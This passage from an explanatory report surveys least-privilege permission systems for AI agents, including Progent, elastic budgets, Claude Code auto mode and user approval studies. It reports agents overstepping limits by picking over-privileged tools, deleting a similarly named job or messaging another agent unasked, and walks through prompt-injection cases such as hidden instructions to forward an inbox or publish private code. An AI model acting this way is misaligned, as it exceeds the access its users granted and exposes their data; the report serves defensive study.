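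Noyan blames many of the remaining errors on permissions that are too broad. "Read databases" made up a quarter of the unnecessary grants, and it covers a database of public holidays as well as one of salaries. Finer permissions would help, which supports granting access page by page. But a classifier for Dana's workspace might then have to choose among 1,000 pages instead of 15 permissions, and we can't infer its accuracy on 1,000 from its accuracy on 15.

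Every test task was legitimate, and no agent carried any of them out. If an attacker altered a task's description, the classifier would grant whatever the altered version seemed to require. A live agent might have found another way to finish some tasks that the evaluation counted as broken.

### Widening access during a task

Noyan's classifier decides everything before the agent starts. CapScope, a system for coding agents described in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), also predicts a limit for the whole task before the agent reads any of the project's files. Hidden text in those files can't influence the prediction, but neither can legitimate needs the agent discovers there.

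Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, introduced, lets permissions change as the work goes on. Its rules cover a tool's inputs as well as its name, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. In the main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email says:

1. At first, the agent may only search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack. A language model proposes adding the tools for this, and the user approves.
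3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the posting rule so that messages can go only to that name.
4. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt.

The same hidden instruction could fool the language model that proposes the rules. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that checks logical statements, to compare each proposal with the current rules. Progent applies a proposal automatically only if it allows no calls that the current rules forbid. Any other proposal requires approval, so nothing the agent reads can expand its access without approval. The solver doesn't check whether an addition is a good idea, so it would send Dana both the request for the outage report and an attacker's request for the client list.

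Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks with planted attacks. On AgentDojo, which imitates banking, Slack, travel and office software, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On the other set, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. In these tests, every expansion of the agent's permissions was approved automatically, to represent a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

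Only 6% of the updates were expansions. This figure understates how often Progent would interrupt somebody during a task, because a task can have several updates. If each update had an independent 6% chance of needing approval, a task with ten updates would have a 46% chance of at least one interruption.

For the AgentDojo test, Shi and colleagues also let agents use non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task. The 1.0% therefore shows that attackers could rarely get an agent to do something harmful, but it is weak evidence of how much the agent could read.

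Comparing Progent with a simpler defence helps in deciding how fine-grained permissions should be. The simpler defence asked a language model which tools a task required and removed the rest, without limiting the inputs to the tools that remained. It stopped fewer attacks and broke more tasks, because it could only block a tool completely or allow every use of it.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026) objected that Progent's guarantees depend on correct rules and that hostile text could lead Progent to loosen those rules when it updates them. Progent's May 2026 version requires a person to approve any update that loosens the rules. This answers the second objection if that person can recognise a hostile request.

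### When there is no single smallest set

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, tried to calculate the least access a task requires. MiniScope arranges permissions in a hierarchy, in which permission to manage a calendar, for example, includes permission to read it. It gives each permission a weight and looks for the set with the lowest total weight that covers the task.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether a task can have more than one least permission. An agent that has to find out when Dana is meeting a customer could read either her calendar or the invitation in her email. Neither permission includes the other, so which is "least" depends on whether Dana would rather expose her calendar or her mailbox. MiniScope's costs would settle the question, but only because they include somebody's preference.

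In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise Progent and similar systems for focusing on single calls between an agent and a tool. Their system, SEAgent, labels each agent, tool and database and tracks how information moves between them, so it can also block an agent that misuses another agent's access. They report that no attack succeeded in their benchmarks and that SEAgent completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent. SEAgent's rules are fixed, so it doesn't have to predict what each task requires.

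*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes checking each call correctly from removing permissions the agent has finished using. A system can do the first without the second. In the example above, if the issuer limited Dana's agent to four pages but never withdrew access to the outage report, every call would pass its check, but the agent would still accumulate access.

These systems are hard to rank because researchers haven't agreed on how to evaluate them. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should measure wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. Noyan's evaluation measures wrongful refusals unusually well, but it tested no attacks.

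### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues published their proposal in October 2026. They would let the agent request permissions itself, with each one using up part of a budget, instead of having software predict what a task requires. Their example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub. With an older type of access token, it has about 40 tools, including 16 that can change things, and can use them in every repository (a project's store of code) that its user can open. To summarise one project's open issues, it needs two read-only tools in one repository.

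The owner and the organisation's security staff set three limits:

- The baseline is what the agent always holds. In the example, it can read the issues in two public repositories.
- The envelope is the most it can obtain without a change of policy, here reading and writing code in 50 repositories, 48 of them private.
- The ceiling rules out combinations that are never allowed. A session can't combine untrusted text, private data and a way to publish or change things, much like Willison's three conditions for a leak.

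Any access above the baseline is a temporary lease, and the system charges the agent for it by the minute. To calculate the charge, the system adds up the weights of the permissions, 1 for reading and 3 for writing, and multiplies the total by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains. For a combination of three parts, the multiplier is 1.5 if one part is present and 3 if two are. The system refuses to grant the third part because the multiplier would become infinite. Repeated requests add a surcharge.

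Suppose the user asks the agent to fix a failing build in one of the public repositories. The session already contains untrusted text, because anyone can write an issue there, so reading the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units of the agent's budget a minute. Write access adds a way to publish, which raises the rate for both permissions to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, or 14 with the surcharge. The agent reads for six minutes, then holds both permissions for six minutes and gives them up, using 9 + 84 = 93 units in total. Requesting both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240, so an agent that tries to save its budget also holds less access.

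In another task, a hidden instruction tells an agent summarising issues to collect private code and publish it. The agent requests one private repository a minute, with each using more of its budget than the last, and obtains eight before it has too little left for a ninth. The owner then sees a single request for 22 more private repositories during what should be an issue summary. About ten minutes later, the budget runs out and the system withdraws access to all eight. The agent also tries to publish, but the ceiling blocks this even after the private access has ended, because the agent's context may still contain the code.

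The ceiling prevents the leak here. The budget limits how long the agent has access to each private repository, but an agent can copy a lot of code in a minute, and Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure can take seconds. An issuer that granted only what an issue summary requires would have allowed none of the eight. The ceiling also blocks legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository, unless the owner makes an exception.

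The figures come from a short simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the idea, and Parkinson and colleagues caution against treating them as an empirical result. They leave open whether agents would respond to the prices at all.

### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

To show that agents need such a signal, Parkinson and colleagues cite *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios.

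Each scenario gives an agent a simulated task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three have ordinary permissions and three have more power than the task requires. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager, and can either use the normal HR software or write directly to the employee database and skip the usual checks. Yang and colleagues made the ordinary tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection. They counted a case against the agent if it used a stronger tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

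The rates ranged from under 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. GPT-5.2 used a stronger tool too early in 53 scenarios, but it did so as its first choice in only 5. In 35 of the 53, two ordinary tools had already failed. The finding is therefore better evidence of what agents do when tools fail than of which tools they prefer from the start.

General safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. It made one model much more likely to refuse harmful requests but raised its rate of over-privileged choices from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training that targeted these choices directly worked better and reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

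*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) then ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. It labeled each tool with its permission type and a cost from 1 to 10, but didn't enforce anything. This tests part of the elastic proposal, that agents will use less power if they can see its cost.

| Qwen3.5-397B | No label or instruction | Labels | Labels and an instruction to use the least privilege |
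|---|---|---|---|
| Used a stronger tool too early | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% |
| Used a stronger tool at any point | 77.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% |
| Finished without a stronger tool | 18.8% | 21.5% | 51.1% |
| Finished at all | 96.0% | 94.5% | 90.4% |

With labels alone, the model mostly tried each ordinary tool once before turning to a stronger one, although a second attempt with any ordinary tool would have worked. The instruction to retry helped much more than the labels did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, almost never used a stronger tool too early. But without labels or an instruction, it finished only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually stopped after the errors and reported them.

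Neither study tested newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rates may be out of date. If Dana's agent only has to update complaints, withholding the tool that edits the whole database is still more reliable than labelling it.

Unnecessary power can also come from the software an agent installs. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined skills, packages of instructions and code that people download to extend their agents. Of 68,312 real skills, 6,590, or about 10%, took actions that some user's task didn't permit or require. One was supposed to draw a graph of the user's working hours, but it also sent the report and details of the computer to someone on Telegram. When Wu and colleagues allowed such actions only in tasks that called for them, agents triggered 88.56% fewer and still completed every task in that test. Wu and colleagues generated the tasks, though the skills were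 real.

### Tools, files and pages

Most of this research limits tools or kinds of action, whereas Dana grants access to pages.

| System | What a permission can specify | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Noyan's three checks | A kind of tool, such as reading databases | 600 synthetic tasks, no live agent |
| Progent | A tool and its inputs | Agents in simulated applications |
| Elastic least privilege | A kind of action in one repository | An illustrative simulation |
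| SkillScope | An action within a skill, depending on the task | Real skills, generated tasks |

CapScope can in principle limit access to individual files, because its tools for reading and changing files take a file's location as input. Its fourth tool runs typed commands, which are harder to limit because they can affect many files at once.

Progent could similarly limit which pages an agent can access if a tool takes the page's identifier as an input, as Workato's update_page must. A rule could then let Dana's agent update only the three complaint pages. Unlike a grant on a Notion page, a list of identifiers wouldn't automatically include the 40 subpages. That avoids unneeded access, but the issuer would have to add each subpage that a task required.

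Searches are harder to limit this way because a search query doesn't show which pages the results will come from. To keep salaries out of the results, the server still has to check which pages the agent may read. Dana's page grants could therefore set the outer limit, and task-based rules could narrow the agent's access within it.

None of these experiments took place in a company's real shared workspace, where pages inherit access from one another, colleagues add and restrict pages, and a request like "use the latest figures" might refer to any of several files. Dana therefore can't use Noyan's 23% of broken tasks or Progent's 6% of updates to predict how often a task-based system would interrupt her.

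## How people and organisations grant permissions in practice

Until software can reliably set permissions for each task, people have to do it, either by granting access in advance or by answering approval prompts while the agent works. The most detailed evidence comes from coding agents, whose makers can record how users answer these prompts.

### Where the 93% figure comes from

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before running most commands or changing files. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users approved 93% of these prompts. The figure comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), which mentions it only briefly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* adds that the figure comes from telemetry (usage data the program sends back) and that approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt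 as they see more of them, appeared within weeks.

Neither account gives the number of users, the period or a definition of a prompt. The 93% is a share of prompts, not of users. It excludes file reads, which needed no approval, and presumably any command that a user had told Claude Code to stop asking about. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

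A high approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. Suppose a developer sees 1,000 prompts, of which 5 are dangerous. If she reads every prompt and refuses only those 5, she stops every dangerous command and still approves 99.5% of the prompts, just half a percentage point less than if she had approved them all unread.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of permission requests, which Anthropic sees as a sign of inattention. That comparison is suggestive at best, since a plan gives people more to disagree with, and they may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach.

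### How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic also tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work on a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, and the testers didn't know which behaviour the study was measuring.

Testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but it may also arise because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

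Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product that did better in it. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so developers working on real projects might be more careful. But even if those developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners said they considered how risky an action was, whether it fitted the task and where the agent was running, and that they checked less closely under time pressure. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, as a "don't ask again" button does, because they may only reflect fatigue.

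### Boundaries that remove the need to ask

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the company's first remedy, a sandbox, which is a restricted area where the agent can work without asking. The operating system lets the agent change files in the current project folder but not outside it, and a separate program limits which internet addresses it can contact. If the agent needs something beyond these limits, the user gets a prompt.

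In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. Anthropic didn't publish a comparable figure for accidents or for other companies.

The sandbox resembles page grants because someone sets the limits once and the agent then works freely within them. It restricts reading less than null-first permissions do, since Anthropic later described it as allowing reads. An agent might therefore still find a stray token in an unrelated file, as the agent at PocketOS did, but it couldn't use the token at a hosting provider whose address wasn't on the approved list.

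A programmer's project folder is also an unusually convenient boundary because it already contains most of the files for a job. Dana's complaint pages, customer contracts and refund policy may be in different parts of a workspace, so somebody has to choose them.

### Letting a model answer the prompts

Anthropic's second remedy, auto mode, has a model review actions in the user's place. The agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without review. A classifier checks most other actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

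For example, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Claude Code's auto mode is designed to block this, because the job might belong to someone else. The agent can then look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees. It missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

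Anthropic later compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who uses auto mode and for what. Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026.

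Auto mode doesn't reduce what the agent can reach. It judges each use of that access, and will sometimes be wrong.

### Rules that people write for themselves

Claude Code users can also write rules that allow certain commands without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed everything run through an interpreter such as Python. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. If they cover all active users, about 48% of active users had one of these broad rules. If they cover only those with rules, the share is about 24%.

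A rule that allows Python permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or start other programs. The rule may look narrow, so people may not realise how much they have allowed, as when they grant access to a page that has 40 subpages. Others clearly know they are allowing a lot, since a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks.

Anthropic found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, so experience doesn't simply make people careless. Interruptions can catch an agent that is heading the wrong way on a long job, but they are no use against a deletion that takes nine seconds.

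In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people without a software background do better with rules. Each of 113 Americans supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the day's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

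One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven excessive ones, to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Model screens first | Own rules |
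|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until later, and then usually approved the actions when prompted. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

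Selection may explain part of the high approval rate. People who chose "never" for private information weren't prompted about it, so those who did answer the prompts were more permissive. But selection can't explain why the group blocked less overall, because the total includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Perhaps people felt that writing rules had already protected them, though Yan's figures don't test this.

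The result calls for some caution. Yan at first assigned people to groups randomly, but put all later recruits in the group with rules. After correction for multiple comparisons, that group still showed a statistically reliable difference from the first group, but not from the second. Some "excessive" actions may also have been welcome. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which a real traveller might well want.

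Yan's first group refused about 60% of excessive actions, a far higher share than Anthropic's testers refused. The studies used different people and different actions, which may explain some of the gap. Yan's group may also have done better because there were only 18 prompts, and each explained the action in plain language.

Notion's page grants have no "ask" setting for reading, so Dana either adds a page or leaves it out. Yan's participants mostly avoided committing either way when they had the option, which suggests that people will find null-first setup uncomfortable even when the screens are well designed.

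### What organisations report

Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most respondents considered it more important to restrict AI's access than to anticipate every threat. But when asked to name their two main controls, about a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, making it the least common choice.

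The other three quarters may still set limits, because each respondent could name only two controls. The last-placed answer could also have trailed the others only slightly. If there were seven options, an even split would give each about 29%. Outside containment was among the more popular answers, and it can also restrict an agent's access. Help Net Security doesn't give the exact question or the full list of answers. It doesn't name a sponsor, but its expert comments come from Illumio, which sells security products and would benefit from more interest in such limits.

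The second survey, from 1Password, covered 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies in late May and early June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, agents could reach data outside their approval at about four in ten organisations. The survey also found that 40% of developers gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets, meaning access that remains after the task ends. 1Password is building a product that issues credentials to agents, so it has a direct interest in these findings. Again, the article doesn't give the survey's exact wording, and "outside their approval" could cover both an agent that exceeded a written limit and one that never had a written limit.

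Respondents may not know the answers. In the first survey, 84% said they could see how AI accesses their data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. A company without good records could easily miss excessive access, so the true share might be higher than four in ten. It might also be lower, if staff guessed. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many security staff believe their agents have too much access, but they don't measure how much.

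### Official advice

On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released "Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services" with the US National Security Agency and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) names privilege escalation, in which a program gains more access than it should have, as one of the risks of agents. TechInformed reports that privilege is one of the document's five risk areas.

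Kovalsky, a director at the security vendor Netskope, says an organisation should inventory exactly what an agent can reach before giving it access to data or systems, and revisit the inventory as that access changes. Dana's inventory would include the three pages she chose, the 40 subpages, and any other agents her agent can call.

Kovalsky calls this a federal security requirement. CISA calls the document "joint guidance", and the law firm Reed Smith describes its contents as best practices, so it doesn't appear to bind anyone by itself. Kovalsky also points to separate, existing rules that in principle require US federal agencies to verify access continuously. He cites a survey of 275 federal IT and security leaders, sponsored by Netskope, in which 24% reported high or complete visibility into AI activity through programming interfaces. Most of the others would presumably struggle to produce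 the inventory.

Researchers, AI companies and public bodies that met in Singapore the same month also included least privilege among ten principles for managing agents. Their document describes research priorities and emerging practices and has no legal force.

### Why agents get more access than they need

One explanation is that nobody can foresee what an agent will need. In Parkinson and colleagues' GitHub example, a token with just enough access to summarise issues does not have enough for the next task, fixing a failed build.

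This can't be the whole explanation, because people also give predictable software too much access. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are scripts that run set steps automatically. It is much easier to work out what access a workflow needs than what an agent needs, yet 99.8% of the workflows had more than they needed.

Interruptions probably matter more. A refusal stops work immediately, while the harm from excessive access may never happen or may fall on somebody else. Claude Code users wrote rules that allow almost anything, and people in Notion's alpha test gave their agents broad access to Slack. Kovalsky adds that broad access is faster to set up. Jason Meller of 1Password concludes that security has to become the easy option, because companies have spent 20 years unsuccessfully asking people to slow down.

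Access also tends to grow. Saltzer and Schroeder counted on people to report missing access, but if administrators change grants only when somebody complains, nearly every change will be an addition. After a year, an agent may still have access it needed only for a dozen finished jobs.

Kovalsky cites Drift, an AI sales chat agent, as an example of access that nobody revisited. Companies had connected Drift to their customer records in Salesforce. In August 2025, attackers stole its access tokens and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. Kovalsky says the tokens gave access to more than any single workflow required. Narrower tokens would have limited the data the attackers could take, though they wouldn't have prevented the theft of the tokens themselves.

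These explanations call for different remedies. Automatic scoping might help if access needs are hard to foresee. A sandbox or a better page picker reduces interruptions. Removing access that is no longer needed still requires an expiry date or a person assigned to remove it.

### Starting broad and tightening later

If nobody can predict an agent's needs, a company could give it broad access in a small pilot, record what it uses and remove the rest. Suppose Dana lets her agent read 60 pages for two weeks, and its log shows that it opened 9. She can then limit it to those 9. Her colleagues also get a useful agent from the first day, so they have less reason to look for an unapproved one.

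The two-week log won't include the quarterly report, and the agent may have opened some of the 9 pages without needing them. A pilot also shows only how the model used in it behaves. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, reports that in November 2025 the company gave an incident-response agent a newer model and changed nothing else. For the first time, the agent asked another agent over Slack to write a fix for the fault it had found. A person reviewed the fix before it went live, so no harm resulted. Clinton concludes that companies should limit an agent's access and actions without relying on what they believe the current model can do.

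He also recommends a small pilot that starts with narrow access. Anthropic enables an agent for a small group, grants the narrowest capability that completes the task, and expands access after watching what the agent does. People will complain about missing pages, so the process doesn't rely on anyone remembering to review the grants. A broad pilot becomes safe only if someone removes access that nobody is complaining about.

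Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio says that organisations often plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". He offers no figures, and neither survey measured how many companies tightened access after a pilot. His claim does fit the evidence on persistent access, and a manager would understandably hesitate to change the permissions of an agent that works.

A broad pilot is therefore reasonable only if the agent has read-only access, can't send information outside the company, and can't see anything whose disclosure would do serious harm. These limits matter even in a short pilot because a leak can't be undone. The broad access should also end automatically unless someone decides to extend it. Notion's page grants and Microsoft's Selected grants have no expiry date, so Dana's company would need a script to remove access to the 60 pages after two weeks,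 or a calendar reminder, which Dana might ignore.
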